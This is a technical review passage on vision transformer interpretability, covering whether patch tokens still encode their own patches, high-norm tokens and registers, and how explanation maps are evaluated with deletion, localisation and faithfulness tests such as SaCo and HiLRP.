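The main argument that a patch's embedding still describes that patch is that residual connections carry each token forward. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared the length of the vector that each residual connection carries with the length of the vector that attention or the MLP adds to it. In ViT-B/16, the additions made up a large part of the patch tokens in the lower half of the network, but the residual connections dominated in the upper half, so the patch tokens changed less there.

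They also compared final-layer tokens with the original patches using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether images that are similar in one set of vectors are also similar in the other. Interior tokens were most similar to the patch at their own position, while edge tokens also resembled other edge patches. ResNet features were much less closely tied to position.

This shows that a token's own patch ranks first, but not how much of the token comes from it. If a token were 10% its own patch and 90% a blend of the other 195, its own patch would still be the best match.

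The result also depended on how the model classified images. When Raghu's group trained a vision transformer to average its patch tokens instead of using a class token, the final tokens were much less localised, and a single token could identify the class about as well as all the tokens pooled. TS-CAM and ICE also train on averages over patches, although ICE leaves out patches it labels as background. Training a patch classifier this way could weaken the link between each token and its patch, which the classifier's map relies on.

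More direct evidence comes from LLaVA, a model that passes patch embeddings from a CLIP image encoder to a language model, which then answers questions about the image. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) replaced the embeddings at an object's position with an average embedding. LLaVA then stopped mentioning the object in 33% of the images where it had previously done so. Replacing the neighbouring embeddings as well raised this to 72%, so some of the information had spread to the surrounding patches.

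Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, ran a similar test in which LLaVA-7B had to list the objects in each photograph:

| Tokens replaced | Share of all tokens | Objects named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.1% |
| Random | 8% | 56.6% |
| Highest integrated gradients | 8% | 44.0% |
| At the object's position | 8% | 19.4% |
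| At the object's position and next to it | 14% | 11.3% |

Most of the information about an object is therefore at its own position. The remaining 19.4% suggests that some is elsewhere, because the experimenters had selected photographs in which the models failed to identify the object once it was painted out. The experiment supports the assumption that a patch's embedding still describes that patch in CLIP, but it can't show what information from the embeddings reaches a class token. LLaVA's language model was trained to use patch tokens, whereas an ordinary classifier uses only the class token's output.

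### Background tokens that store global information

Some tokens don't describe their own patches. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model were "high-norm tokens", with output vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40 and appeared mostly in uniform background areas, where a patch looks like its neighbours.

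Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes to find out what these tokens contained. A probe could identify a patch's position from an ordinary token 41.7% of the time, but from a high-norm token only 22.8%. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but much better for classifying the whole image. On photographs of aircraft, a probe identified the aircraft model for 17.1% of images from a single ordinary token and 79.1% from a single high-norm token, not far below the 87.3% for the class token.

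They think large, well-trained models learn to recognise patches with little useful content and reuse those tokens to store information about the whole image. If so, a bright spot on empty sky in an attention map may mean that the class token collected information stored there about the plane, and the sky itself may not have mattered.

Darcet and colleagues added registers, extra tokens that give the model somewhere else to store this information. Registers start from learned values, as the class token does, but correspond to no patch, and the model discards them after the last layer. In models trained with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, though the researchers generally used four.

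In a smaller DINOv2 model, registers hardly changed the position probe's score on ordinary tokens, which was 66.3% without registers and 65.8% with them. Registers therefore remove the worst exceptions but don't undo the mixing in the remaining patches.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated these tests on more models. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and DeiT3 is a newer version of DeiT, trained on labelled photographs. "High-norm" here means the top 2% of each model's tokens by length:

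| Probe's accuracy | DINOv2-G | DINOv2-S | OpenCLIP-B | DeiT3-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, ordinary token | 45.5% | 28.1% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| Position, high-norm token | 7.6% | 19.2% | 8.2% | 7.1% |
| Image class, ordinary token | 50.0% | 55.6% | 59.2% | 69.2% |
| Image class, high-norm token | 68.3% | 57.0% | 69.5% | 79.0% |
| Image class, class token | 81.6% | 74.8% | 75.8% | 81.1% |

Ordinary tokens differ between models. In DeiT3-M, a probe could rarely tell where an ordinary token came from. Its guesses were off by 4.3 patches on average, compared with 5.4 for always guessing the centre of the image. Yet one randomly chosen ordinary token was enough to identify the image's class 69% of the time, so information about the class had evidently spread over much of the grid, well beyond the high-norm tokens.

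Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute DINOv2's better results to its training, which includes a loss for predicting the content of hidden patches. This loss encourages each patch token to keep local information, and DeiT3's training has no such loss. A token can lose information about its position and still keep the patch's content, but DeiT3-M also had the largest pixel reconstruction error of these four models.

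They also found that some patches in DINOv2-L received unusually high attention even though their tokens had ordinary norms. Filtering out high-norm tokens therefore won't remove every misleading spot from an attention map.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons in the MLP of layer 6. Changing where such neurons were active could move the high-norm tokens to any position, or into an extra token that started as all zeros. The extra token then worked as a register without retraining. It raised the mean IoU of OpenCLIP's last-layer attention maps from 34.7 to 40.0, but DINOv2's only from 38.3 to 38.9.

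Jiang's group also used the neurons to hide part of an image from CLIP, which can misclassify an object when someone writes the name of a different object on it. Such writing caused misclassification in 50.5% of their test images. When they moved high-norm tokens onto the writing, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the writing (7.6%). This suggests that the model loses a patch's content when its token becomes high-norm, rather than moving it elsewhere. Normally the loss is small because these tokens appear in areas with little to describe.

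Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, question whether high-norm tokens store global information. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a token's vector into a small number of active features. In layer 8 of DINOv2-small, the features of high-norm tokens mostly described texture and background. Removing the five most active features reduced the similarity between the model's original and altered representations by 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for register features.

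But Darcet and colleagues found no separate group of high-norm tokens in the small DINOv2 model. Varma's group selected the top 2.37% of tokens by norm, so many of these may have been ordinary background tokens. The register result is also hard to interpret as evidence about what the features mean, because removing the five least active features reduced similarity by almost as much (47.05%).

Patch tokens may also be poor because the network processes them with the same weights as the class token, although the two serve different purposes. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) gave the two types separate normalisation layers and, in the early layers, separate weights for queries, keys and values. Average segmentation scores rose by up to 2.2 points on a model that already had another remedy for high-norm tokens, so suppressing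 those tokens hadn't solved the whole problem.

### Background patches that resemble the class token

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, go further and argue that the problem affects much of the background. They define a patch score as the cosine similarity between a patch's output embedding x and the class token's output embedding c:

patch score = (x · c) / (‖x‖ ‖c‖)

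The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, background patches had most of the high scores, even though the class token determines the prediction and might be expected to align most with patches on the object.

Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the input image and classified it again. Masking the highest-scoring patches, up to 70% of the image, didn't reduce accuracy and sometimes slightly improved it. Masking the lowest-scoring patches instead cut accuracy by as much as 60%. A map of this model's patch scores would therefore highlight almost exactly the patches whose pixels the model didn't need.

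To compare models, they measured how often the highest-scoring patch fell inside the object's bounding box. The supervised ViT scored 42.7%, against 68.4% for a ResNet. The ViT's score may be worse than chance, since Nishankar and colleagues reported 59% for a random point, though on different images. A ViT with registers scored 41.5%, so removing high-norm tokens didn't help.

Shi and colleagues call the cause "lazy aggregation". An image label doesn't specify where the object is, and global attention lets information about the object spread into the many background tokens. They argue that the class token then uses those background tokens as a shortcut. They support this with an experiment that limited attention to local windows in every layer of a smaller model. The share of top patches inside the box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

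The masking test shows that the background's pixels weren't needed, but it doesn't establish the shortcut. A masked patch still has a token, which the network can use for storage. The patch score compares vectors after the last layer, where patch tokens can no longer affect the prediction. Schaffer and colleagues proved that an equally good classifier can have either order, so high background scores needn't show reliance on the background.

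Schaffer's group also found the opposite order in another ViT-B/16. They used a different training run, the second-to-last layer, and the model's own classifier instead of cosine similarity. Any of these could explain the difference, so knowing a model's architecture isn't enough to know how to read its patch map.

The remedy that Shi and colleagues propose, LaSt-ViT, changes how the model builds the vector that it classifies:

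1. Take each patch's output embedding and smooth its numbers along the vector, using a Fourier transform to weaken rapid changes.
2. Give each number a stability score, the smoothed value divided by the size of the change. If smoothing turns 2.0 into 1.9, the score is 1.9 / 0.1 = 19. If it turns 2.0 into 1.0, the score is 1.
3. For each dimension of the embedding, average the K patches with the highest stability scores. The averages together form the image's vector.

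Counting how often the model selects each patch gives a map, and the most-selected patches usually lie on the object. Training this way raised the share of top patches inside the box from 42.7% to 55.1% for the supervised ViT and from 44.5% to 69.7% for DINO. It also removed the high-norm tokens.

Smoothing along the vector is odd because the order of an embedding's dimensions is normally arbitrary, but the model can presumably adapt to it during training. In a supervised ViT-B/32, selecting 7 of the 49 patches for each dimension, instead of averaging all 49, doubled the score on an object-location test from 15.8 to 32.1. Classification accuracy was practically the same (64.8% against 64.9%). But LaSt-ViT has to be trained from the start, so it can't repair the map of a classifier already in use.

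### Moving tokens between images

Probes and similarity scores show what a token contains, but not whether the network uses it. The counting experiment in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* tests both, using a ViT-B/32 that counts black squares and rectangles on a plain grid. Every object fills whole patches, so no patch contains both object and background. The model counted perfectly on training and test images.

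The experimenters took pairs of images that differed by one or more objects and copied tokens from one run into the same position and layer of the other. They also trained probes to read the total count from a single token:

| Layers | Probe on an object's token | Effect of copying an object's token | Probe on the class token | Effect of copying the class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Inaccurate | Adds or removes that object | Inaccurate | None |
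| Middle | Improving, still inaccurate | Moves the count towards the other image's | Above 90% | None |
| Final | Above 90% | None | Above 90% | Changes the count to the other image's |

The middle row shows the problem for patch explanations. Copying the token of an object that was in both images could lower the count from 2 to 1 or raise it from 1 to 2. A map that attributed this effect to that token's patch would be wrong, because the pixels there were identical in both images.

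By the stage shown in the final row, a probe can read the total count from an object's token, but replacing that token has no effect on the output. This is a reason for caution with patch classifiers, which may also detect information in a token that doesn't affect the model's decision.

The pattern held across 20 image pairs, but the transferred information was imprecise. In one test, the experimenters copied the rectangle's token from a four-object image into an image that contained only the rectangle. The count rose to 2 in layers 7 to 9 and never reached 4. Counting also requires combining information from the whole image, so it may encourage more mixing than recognising a single animal does.

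### Finding the patches behind a feature

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) tested the assumption on photographs in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14. Researchers usually work out what a feature means by looking at the patches where it is most active. Han and colleagues' method, Causal Feature Explanation, instead applies an attribution method such as AttnLRP to the feature's activation to find the input patches that produced it.

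One feature, named "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor. Attribution traced this activation to spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture. Someone who looked only at the most active patch would have concluded that the feature detected floors.

An insertion test compared the two approaches by measuring the feature's activation instead of a class probability. Across the layers, inserting patches in order of attribution restored the feature faster than inserting them in order of activation, and AttnLRP did better than integrated gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP. The improvement over activation order was modest for features that were already active in the right place.

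Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Before layer 9, few features were active in the wrong place, and all of those were on the class token. The share of such features peaked at about 14% in layer 22, near the end of the network. These features tended to represent abstract or composite ideas such as "three" or "knight in armour". The count depends on the researchers' judgement, but it implies that even in the upper layers of CLIP, most features are active near the evidence for them.

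### When the assumption holds

In early layers, it is fairly safe to assume that a patch's embedding still describes that patch. From the middle of the network onwards, this depends on the training objective. DINOv2's objective requires tokens to describe their own patches, and it is reasonable to read them that way in versions with registers. CLIP's tokens mostly represent objects where they appear in the image, with exceptions for abstract features and high-norm tokens. The assumption is weakest for supervised classifiers, because their training gives the final patch tokens no direct signal. For these models, researchers should check a last-layer map by removing patches from the input before treating it as an explanation.

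A version of the counting experiment could show whether token k still describes patch k in a particular classifier. The experimenter would make two altered copies of a photograph, changing only the pixels of patch k in copy A, and changing the object or scenery elsewhere but not patch k in copy B. They would then run the original photograph twice, replacing token k just before the last attention step with the token from A in one run and the token from B in the other, and record how far the class score moves from its original value each time.

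If the token from A moves the score by 0.5 and the token from B moves it by 0.1, token k mainly passes on information about its own patch. If the numbers are reversed, a map that shows the token's score at patch k is misleading. The test should cover many patches and photographs, with high-norm tokens counted separately, and the changes should be small enough that the transplanted token still fits its new surroundings.

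For ICE and other classifiers that use output embeddings, the equivalent test is to keep patch k's pixels fixed, change the rest of the photograph, and see whether the patch keeps its label.

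## Whether an explanation should cover the object or the evidence used

Even if every token described only its own patch, people would still disagree about which patches a good map should mark. Some think the map should cover the object the class name refers to. Others think it should mark whatever influenced the prediction, whether that is the whole object, part of it or something in the background. Maps that cover the object do well on segmentation tests, and maps that find what influenced the prediction do well on deletion tests.

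Suppose a dog covers 40 of the 196 patches, but the classifier uses only five patches on its head and five on a lead lying next to it. A map of those ten patches shows exactly the evidence used, but its IoU with the dog is 0.11, because the two masks share five patches and together cover 45. A map of the whole dog has an IoU of 1, even though it includes 35 patches that made no difference to the prediction and omits the five on the lead that the classifier used.

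There are good reasons to want the fuller map. Yuan and colleagues argue that a map should show the complete object as well as fine details. They also used their Transition Attention Maps to outline objects in PASCAL VOC photographs, with a classifier trained only on class labels. This task requires covering the whole object, whether or not the classifier used every part of it. The outlines reached a mean IoU of 51.28% on the test images, compared with 32.77% for the relevance rule.

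Another reason is overdetermination. If a dog's head and body are each enough for the prediction, someone checking the model would want to know about both. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies every region with a substantial influence on the output, and no others. By that definition, a map should cover the whole object only if the model uses the whole object.

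### A horse classified as a fence

One of Yuan's test photographs is labelled "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse, but also contains a wooden fence. ViT-B/16 gave "worm fence" a probability of 93.7% and "sorrel" 5.5%. A map of the horse would match the label but wouldn't explain the model's prediction, so a faithful map has to mark the fence. Transition Attention Maps and the relevance rule both marked it, while rollout highlighted details that had little to do with the decision. Yuan's group judged the maps by eye. A stronger test would have been to paint over the fence and check whether "sorrel" became the top prediction.

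The localisation test could compare the map with the fence's outline instead, since the fence is also an object, but this doesn't work when the evidence is scenery. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022) describes a bus in snow that DeiT-B classified as a snowplow, and a porcupine by the ocean that ViT-L classified as a sea lion. Neither photograph contains an object of the predicted class to outline. If the relevance maps are right, the models relied on the snow and the water.

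Some maps marked only a few spots on the object, even when the model's confidence was above 90%. If the model relied on only those spots, the maps are accurate and show that it uses too little of the object. Someone who wants an explanation to cover the object would still call them bad maps.

Sometimes a map can't explain a model's mistake. In another of Yuan's examples, the model classified a "space heater" as an "electric fan" with a probability of 87.9%, presumably based on the appliance itself. A map highlighting the appliance would be correct for either class, so it wouldn't show why the model chose "electric fan".

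### Deleting a bird that stays visible

The opposite problem arose when Englebert and colleagues compared integrated gradients with their own Transformer Input Sampling on a photograph of a jacamar, a tropical bird. Integrated gradients did better on the deletion test because the class probability fell faster when they removed its top-ranked pixels. But those pixels were scattered over the picture, and after 50 of the 224 steps a person could still easily recognise the bird. By then, removing the pixels ranked highest by Transformer Input Sampling had masked the bird.

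Each step removes 224 pixels, so 50 steps remove 22% of the image, or an average of 57 of the 256 pixels in each patch. Integrated gradients scores every pixel separately, so its deletions can damage nearly every patch without completely removing any. Input sampling can't spread its deletions this way because it scores whole patches.

The result wasn't peculiar to one photograph. These are the averages for ViT-Base on 5,000 images, with four fillers:

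| Filler | Deletion, integrated gradients | Deletion, input sampling | Insertion, integrated gradients | Insertion, input sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Black | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Random values | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Blur | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Integrated gradients ranked first of 11 methods on deletion with every filler. On insertion, it ranked last with three fillers and first with blur. A blurred copy already shows the bird's rough shape, so a few sharp pixels may be enough to complete it, whereas the same pixels on a plain background are isolated dots. The model is evidently very sensitive to these pixels, but they aren't enough on their own for it to recognise the bird.

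The map is supposed to explain the model's decision, not a person's, so it is not a problem in itself that a person can still see the bird. A more serious concern is that the speckled pattern left by the deletions may mislead the model, which would lower the probability for reasons unrelated to missing evidence. Integrated gradients also did much worse than the simple rule when Mehri and colleagues removed whole patches, so its success on deletion seems to depend on removing individual pixels.

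### Training the model to use the object

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf respond to background reliance by changing the model. Their method, RobustViT, fine-tunes a trained vision transformer until its relevance falls mostly on the foreground. At each training step it computes a relevance map by multiplying attention by gradients, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and compares the map with a mask of the object. The loss is

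L = 0.8 × (2 × L_bg + 0.3 × L_fg) + 0.2 × L_class

L_bg penalises relevance on the background, L_fg penalises foreground relevance below 1, and L_class rewards confidence in the class the model already predicts. Chefer and colleagues gave the background term nearly seven times the weight of the foreground term, partly because demanding full relevance across the object could stop the model from concentrating on specific features. So even a method designed to move relevance onto the object doesn't require it to cover the whole object.

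The fine-tuning needs only 1,500 photographs, three from each of 500 classes. Masks that a self-supervised model found automatically worked about as well as masks drawn by people. With the hand-drawn masks, top-1 accuracy changed as follows:

| Test set | ViT-B before | ViT-B after | Average change over seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 81.5% | 80.3% | −0.8 |
| ImageNet-v2 (new photographs of the same kind) | 71.1% | 70.0% | −0.3 |
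| ImageNet-A (unusually difficult photographs) | 16.0% | 24.1% | +5.8 |
| ObjectNet (varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints) | 35.1% | 42.2% | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R (art, sculptures and other renditions) | 33.8% | 36.3% | +2.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.4% | 36.2% | +0.9 |

Accuracy drops slightly on familiar photographs and rises under changed conditions. The gains are smallest for art and sketches, which often have a plain background or none. This fits the idea that the models had stopped relying on backgrounds. Two older methods that penalise gradients on the background gained less when Chefer's group applied them in the same way, bringing ViT-B to 36.7% and 38.1% on ObjectNet.

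These results also support the relevance maps. Correcting the maps improved accuracy on shifted test sets that played no part in training, which would be hard to explain if the maps had nothing to do with what the models used. But the maps are only loosely related to the models' decisions. When Chefer and colleagues left out L_class, the maps came to resemble the object outlines while accuracy collapsed.

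Fine-tuning raised the mean IoU of ViT-B's maps from 58.3 to 65.8. The same rule produced both sets of maps, and the training directly targeted overlap with the object, so the gain reflects a change in the model rather than a better explanation method. If the original DeiT-B classified a bus as a snowplow because of the snow, a map from the fine-tuned version that marks the bus doesn't explain that mistake. RobustViT repairs the classifier, but explaining the original's failures still requires the original weights.

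### Rankings under different tests

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, argue that the usual removal tests are inadequate even for people who care only about evidence. By the time a deletion test reaches the lowest-ranked pixels, it has removed everything else, so it never compares their effect directly with that of the top-ranked pixels. It also uses only the order of the scores and ignores how far apart they are. Their alternative is the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient, or SaCo:

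1. Sort the pixels by score, divide them into equal groups and add up the scores in each group.
2. Replace one group at a time with the image's mean value, leaving the others intact, and record how far the predicted class's probability falls.
3. For each pair of groups, take the difference between their total scores. Count it as positive if the higher-scoring group caused at least as large a fall, and as negative otherwise.
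4. Add up the signed differences and divide by the sum of their absolute sizes.

The result lies between −1 and 1. Take three groups:

| Group | Total score | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 |

Group 1 is correctly ranked above the other two, which adds 3 and 5. Groups 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, which subtracts 2. SaCo is therefore (3 + 5 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. If the map had given groups 2 and 3 scores of 2.1 and 1.9, SaCo would be 0.95, because their wrong order would then count for much less.

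If a map gives the whole object one score and the background another, SaCo doesn't penalize it for failing to show which part of the object mattered, because pairs with equal scores contribute zero. SaCo also shares leave-one-out's weakness on images where any of several patches would be enough to support the prediction.

Wu's group tried ten explanation methods on three models (ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B) and three datasets. SaCo's rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.22 with those of four existing removal tests, which correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. They also report that the existing tests don't reliably distinguish advanced methods from random scores. The low correlations show that SaCo measures something different, but not that it's a better measure of faithfulness. The older kind of test can also detect random maps in some settings, as Mehri's patch deletion test did on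 ViT-B.

Attention maps still improve under SaCo, as in most of the removal tests, when a method adds gradients and combines several layers.

Rankings on localisation tests can be equally fragile. Chefer, Gur and Wolf set the threshold at each map's mean value, and the relevance rule clearly beat rollout on mean IoU. Yuan's group set it at 30% of the maximum, and rollout scored slightly higher, 57.17 against 55.70. The implementations may also have differed, but the threshold matters a lot when one map is spread out and the other has a few sharp peaks.

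Yuan and colleagues measured this difference in spread. About the same share of each map's total score fell inside the object's box (54% for rollout and 56% for the relevance rule). But on recall, which rises as a map fills the box, rollout scored 20.17% and the relevance rule 1.26%. Rollout ranked first of five maps on a measure that combined this share with recall, although it ranked fourth on both insertion and deletion.

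### Repeating a faithfulness claim

Hu and colleagues (2024) said that they could make a vision transformer's explanations faithful by adding random noise to the image, removing it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into pictures) and giving the result to the transformer. They call an attention map faithful if small changes to the image leave most of the map's top-ranked positions in place and barely change the model's prediction.

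Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, tried to reproduce the results and objected that this definition describes robustness. A map that always marked the same few central patches would meet the condition on top-ranked positions but explain nothing. They also found a counterexample to one theorem and a gap in the proof of another, and offered revised versions of both.

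The segmentation experiment involved an attack, which makes small changes to the pixels that are designed to mislead the model. Both groups then compared the maps with object outlines, so this test of "faithfulness" measured overlap with the object. The scores are mean IoU:

| Map | Original study | Reproduction, ViT-B | Reproduction, DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
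| Rollout | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| LRP | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Relevance rule | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Relevance rule with denoising | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

In the reproduction, denoising still improved the relevance rule, but scores no longer rose steadily from raw attention to the relevance rule. Grad-CAM and LRP did worse than raw attention, and rollout equalled or beat the relevance rule. Denoising also raised rollout's score on ViT-B to 0.58, equal to the relevance rule's, but lowered raw attention's score on DeiT-B from 0.44 to 0.38.

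Kurek's group had only an outdated version of the original code, which may explain some of the differences. In positive and negative perturbation tests on 4,000 ImageNet photographs, the methods ranked in the same order as in the original study. Kurek's group also disputes that the method is efficient, because denoising made some explanations more than ten times slower.

### Changing how patches disappear

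Poolpol and colleagues tested seven explanation methods on breast MRI scans. Their classifier, built on a DINOv3 vision transformer, labels each scan as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It was right for 57% of the 116 test scans. They ran the deletion test with three pixel values and with attention masking. Lower scores are better:

| Map | Black | White | Image's minimum | Attention masking |
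|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient rollout and Grad-SAM both weight attention by gradients, but only gradient rollout multiplies the layers together. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over the image.

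Grad-CAM and gradient rollout are the top two methods with every kind of removal, but their order changes and their confidence intervals overlap. The test hardly works with black filler, because the best map scores only 0.009 better than a random order. Poolpol's black was darker than anything in the test scans, so the model may have been reacting to the filler. Attention masking separates the methods from a random order much more clearly.

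Poolpol and colleagues also checked how much of the lead came from knowing which class to explain. They averaged each method's maps over the three classes to make them class-agnostic. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475 and gradient rollout's from 0.336 to 0.409, compared with 0.407 for last-layer attention and 0.413 for plain rollout. Averaging may also damage a good map, but the result suggests that class-specific methods outscore plain attention mostly because they have access to the class.

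Poolpol's group show a malignant scan in which all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion. Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse, but the method tied for the best deletion score over the whole test set. A doctor who chose between these methods by how neatly they marked the lesion could easily have chosen a less faithful one.

### Changing the architecture

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs to test 13 methods on eight networks. Besides ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, it includes newer designs such as Swin, which limits attention to local windows, and EfficientViT, which replaces softmax attention with a cheaper linear version. These are some of the pointing-game scores, for which a random point would get about 0.6:

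| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM++ weights each position using higher-order derivatives, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The rank correlation between two networks' orderings of the methods averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order, and was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. A ranking from a convolutional network is therefore a poor guide to choosing a method for a transformer.

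Grad-CAM's lead also shrinks on a stricter test, which measures the share of a method's total score that falls inside the object's exact outline. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM's share is only 51%, despite its perfect pointing-game score. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradients vary under noise, matches or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Grad-CAM still does poorly on EfficientViT-B2, with 27% compared with 18% for an uninformative map. No method exceeds 60% on any network, but the score outside the outline isn't necessarily an error, since the networks may have used the background.

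The benchmark's main faithfulness test couldn't rank the methods. Faithfulness correlation changes random sets of pixels and checks whether the sets with higher total scores cause larger changes in the output. The averages ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and a statistical test found no significant difference between methods (p = 0.57). This may reflect the settings more than the maps. Each set contained only 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, so the output would probably change very little. Nishankar's group also took the absolute value of every score first, which turns evidence against a class into evidence for it.

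Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, propose a relevance method for all these designs. HiLRP sorts a network's operations into four types and has one rule for each:

- **Linear maps.** It divides relevance among the inputs by their contributions, giving extra weight to positive ones.
- **Products of two computed quantities.** It treats one factor as a constant and passes all the relevance through the other. In attention, the weights are constant and the values receive the relevance.
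- **Normalisation and gating.** It treats the divisor or gate as a constant.
- **Rearrangement.** When the network only moves numbers around, as in dividing tokens into windows, the relevance moves with them.

For linear maps, HiLRP gives positive contributions 25% extra weight. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2 with relevance 2. Ordinary LRP assigns the inputs relevances of 3 and −1. HiLRP raises the 3 to 3.75 before dividing the relevance between them, so they get 2.73 and −0.73. The total is still 2, but the negative evidence counts for less.

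The *HiLRP* paper compares HiLRP with 14 earlier methods on ten architectures and concludes that none of the 14 is reliable on every family of vision transformer. Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT, rollout needs a class token and ordinary attention matrices, and several gradient methods vary widely. HiLRP scores between 0.96 and 0.98 in the pointing game on Swin, PVT-v2, MaxViT and two sizes of EfficientViT. The paper does not independently confirm the August benchmark, because the two papers have the same lead author and most of their scores for the earlier methods are identical.

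The conclusion also depends on what counts as reliable. LIME scores between 0.80 and 0.90 on all eight transformers, a much narrower range than HiLRP's 0.70 to 0.98. HiLRP's lowest score is on plain ViT-B, where eight of the 14 earlier methods beat it. Nishankar and colleagues accept a lower localisation score there in order to preserve more of the relevance. AttnLRP's softmax rule would mark the object better on ViT-B, but in their comparison it preserved only 0.29 of the relevance, against 0.82 for their own rule.

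Their stronger argument is about the sum of the relevance scores. When they applied AttnLRP to five of the newer networks without adding rules for the new operations, the total relevance was zero on four and about three times the class score on Swin-B. The maps still scored 0.80 to 0.98 in the pointing game, so that test can't detect the problem. HiLRP avoids both extremes, but its totals at the pixels are only 0.13 to 0.77 of the class score.

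Nishankar's group also compared the maps with estimated Shapley values for regions of 50 photographs. On EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation was 0.417 for HiLRP, 0.321 for SmoothGrad and 0.077 for Grad-CAM. On a small Swin model, HiLRP and Grad-CAM were nearly equal, at 0.528 and 0.515. The comparison didn't include LIME, the most consistent of the earlier methods in the pointing game.

One control bears directly on whether an explanation should cover the object. A fixed blob in the centre of the picture, the same for every photograph and model, achieved a higher average precision and IoU against object boxes than any of the explanation methods.
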